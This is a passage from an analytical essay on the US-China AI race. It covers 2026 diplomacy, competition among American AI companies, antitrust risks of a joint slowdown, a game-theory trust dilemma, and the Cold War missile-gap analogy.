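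The *Qiushi* essay is some evidence that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously, because *Qiushi* is written largely for the Party's own officials, and frightening them would be an unlikely way to slow down Americans. A country in second place does have a reason to call for caution, and that may partly explain the essay. One essay also doesn't show what Chinese leaders would give up to avoid the danger.

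The two governments have also begun to talk. After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. By early October these plans looked doubtful. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal on 2 October, along with a voluntary accord among the leaders of six American technology companies. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details.

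In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It would go well beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

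Talk of a race has not prevented negotiation, and some American officials think a lead makes negotiation easier. Axios reports that Bessent thinks a safety protocol with China was possible only because the United States was ahead. Chinese officials might draw the opposite lesson and decide to catch up before they agree to one. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, from the German research group PEASEC, describes a middle ground in which countries have chances to cooperate but rarely take them, and this fits the events of 2026 fairly well.

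### The race between American companies

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes two AI races, one between the superpowers and one among a few companies. The word "race" fits the companies much better, because they compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, compare their models on the same tests, and say openly that they are racing.

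American AI companies have competed with each other from the start. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build human-level AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out in 2022. Three years later Altman declared one at OpenAI after Google's Gemini 3 had done well, so both alarms were about an American rival rather than China.

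A company that says it can't slow down because of China may actually be worried about another American company. The distinction matters because the US government has authority over most of the leading companies and could slow them all at once without Chinese consent. Doing so would give up part of the US lead over China, a loss that matters a great deal if a lead could become decisive and much less if it couldn't.

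But slowing down together carries a legal risk. Croucher reports that Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September and that Altman agreed the same day. Six days later, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

American antitrust law lets companies make the same decision independently but not agree on it, so the subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed. The timing helps them a little, but a public reply to a public essay is not in itself an agreement. If the companies did agree, arguing that this made people safer might not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering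 would endanger the public, and the Court answered that Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver partly because of this problem, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Until the companies get an exemption or guidance, racing is legally safer for them than agreeing to stop.

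### Who gains from each description

Nvidia describes the race as a contest for customers, in which every chip it sells in China counts toward an American victory. AI developers have cited the race to ask for lighter regulation, government contracts and faster construction of data centers. The export controls that Anthropic supports also hold back its Chinese competitors. Defense officials can cite the race to ask for more money, and according to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI spending rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

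People who warn that everyone could lose have interests too. Safety organizations get more donations and influence when people believe their warnings, and a company that is already ahead may keep its place if everybody slows down. Critics of the race also stand to gain. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, whose members want protection from AI companies that use their work. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the organizations that Transformer says shaped the Biden administration's policy toward China. Its article criticizes that policy, so the funding doesn't seem to have secured its agreement in this case.

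None of this shows that anybody is wrong. A chip company that says export controls don't work may be right, but its interest in saying so makes its word nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose the company would say so 95 percent of the time if it were true and 90 percent of the time if it were false. A listener who thought the claim 50 percent likely should move to about 51 percent after hearing it. But if the company also points to smuggled chips or Chinese models, the listener can check these facts without trusting the company.

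Interests can also follow from beliefs. After writing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits if other investors come to share his view, but he published it before he bet on it, which suggests that he believes it.

Statements against a speaker's interest deserve more weight. OpenAI said that its pause in September had hurt it competitively, which a company seeking investors would usually rather hide. The admission is not conclusive, though, because a company can also benefit from a reputation for caution.

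### How talk of a race could start one

In a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, another sees them as a threat and responds, and the first takes that response as proof that it was right to worry. Arbel and Tokson think the race metaphor "manufactures" such a dilemma, because each country's investment looks aggressive to the other. A collection of essays covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* similarly warns that the idea of a race is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfill itself.

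In the trust dilemma described earlier, a small rise in suspicion might be enough to start a race. With a 30 percent chance of disaster in any race, the average payoffs were 3 for mutual restraint, 2.8 for racing alone, 1.4 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. A government should therefore race if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is above 12.5 percent. At 10 percent, holding back is worth 2.7 on average and racing 2.66. At 15 percent, holding back is worth 2.55 and racing 2.59. A few belligerent speeches could easily move an estimate from 10 to 15 percent, and once one government starts racing, the other knows its rival is racing and does better by racing too.

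Restraint is much easier to sustain if both governments think racing is more dangerous. If they put the chance of disaster at 60 percent, the tipping point rises to about 64 percent, meaning a government should hold back unless it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is higher than that. Warnings like the one in *Qiushi* could therefore do a lot to offset race talk, if each government believes the other is also afraid.

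### The missile gap

The United States has raced before to close a lead that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

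The missile gap was in America's favor. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence to lower its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles to between 10 and 25. The true number was apparently four. The United States had several dozen, plus others on submarines.

Learning the truth did not stop the build-up. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

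The comparison with AI is good in some ways. Then as now, there was uncertainty about a rival, the rival boasted, and some people gained from alarm. But the Soviet Union really was hostile and building missiles, so a false belief about numbers worsened an existing arms race without creating it. Satellites could also settle the question within a few years. A photograph of a data center doesn't show how good the AI inside it is, so a mistaken belief about AI could last longer.

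### Whether it has already happened

The clearest case of action and reaction so far is in chips. China had tried for decades to build up its chip industry, but Chan says two rounds of American restrictions, on Huawei under the first Trump administration and on advanced chips in 2022 and 2023, greatly accelerated those efforts. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent. Chan calls the drive for self-sufficiency "Manhattan Project-like". Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that such responses will escalate, as a cornered China looks for ways to put pressure on the United States, including over Taiwan.

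However, China was responding to what America did, and would presumably have wanted its own chips even if nobody had used the word "race". Evidence about the effect of the word itself is weaker. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's account, but it describes how race talk in one country could weaken the people in the other who want to slow down.

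The Chinese government's AI+ plan left out AGI, even though it was published about a month after the Action Plan and after years of American talk about beating China to AGI. This fits the suspicion of Rendall and colleagues that China is not yet racing to superintelligence. American policy has already changed where China gets its chips, but there is little sign so far that talk of a race has changed what the Chinese government wants to do with them.
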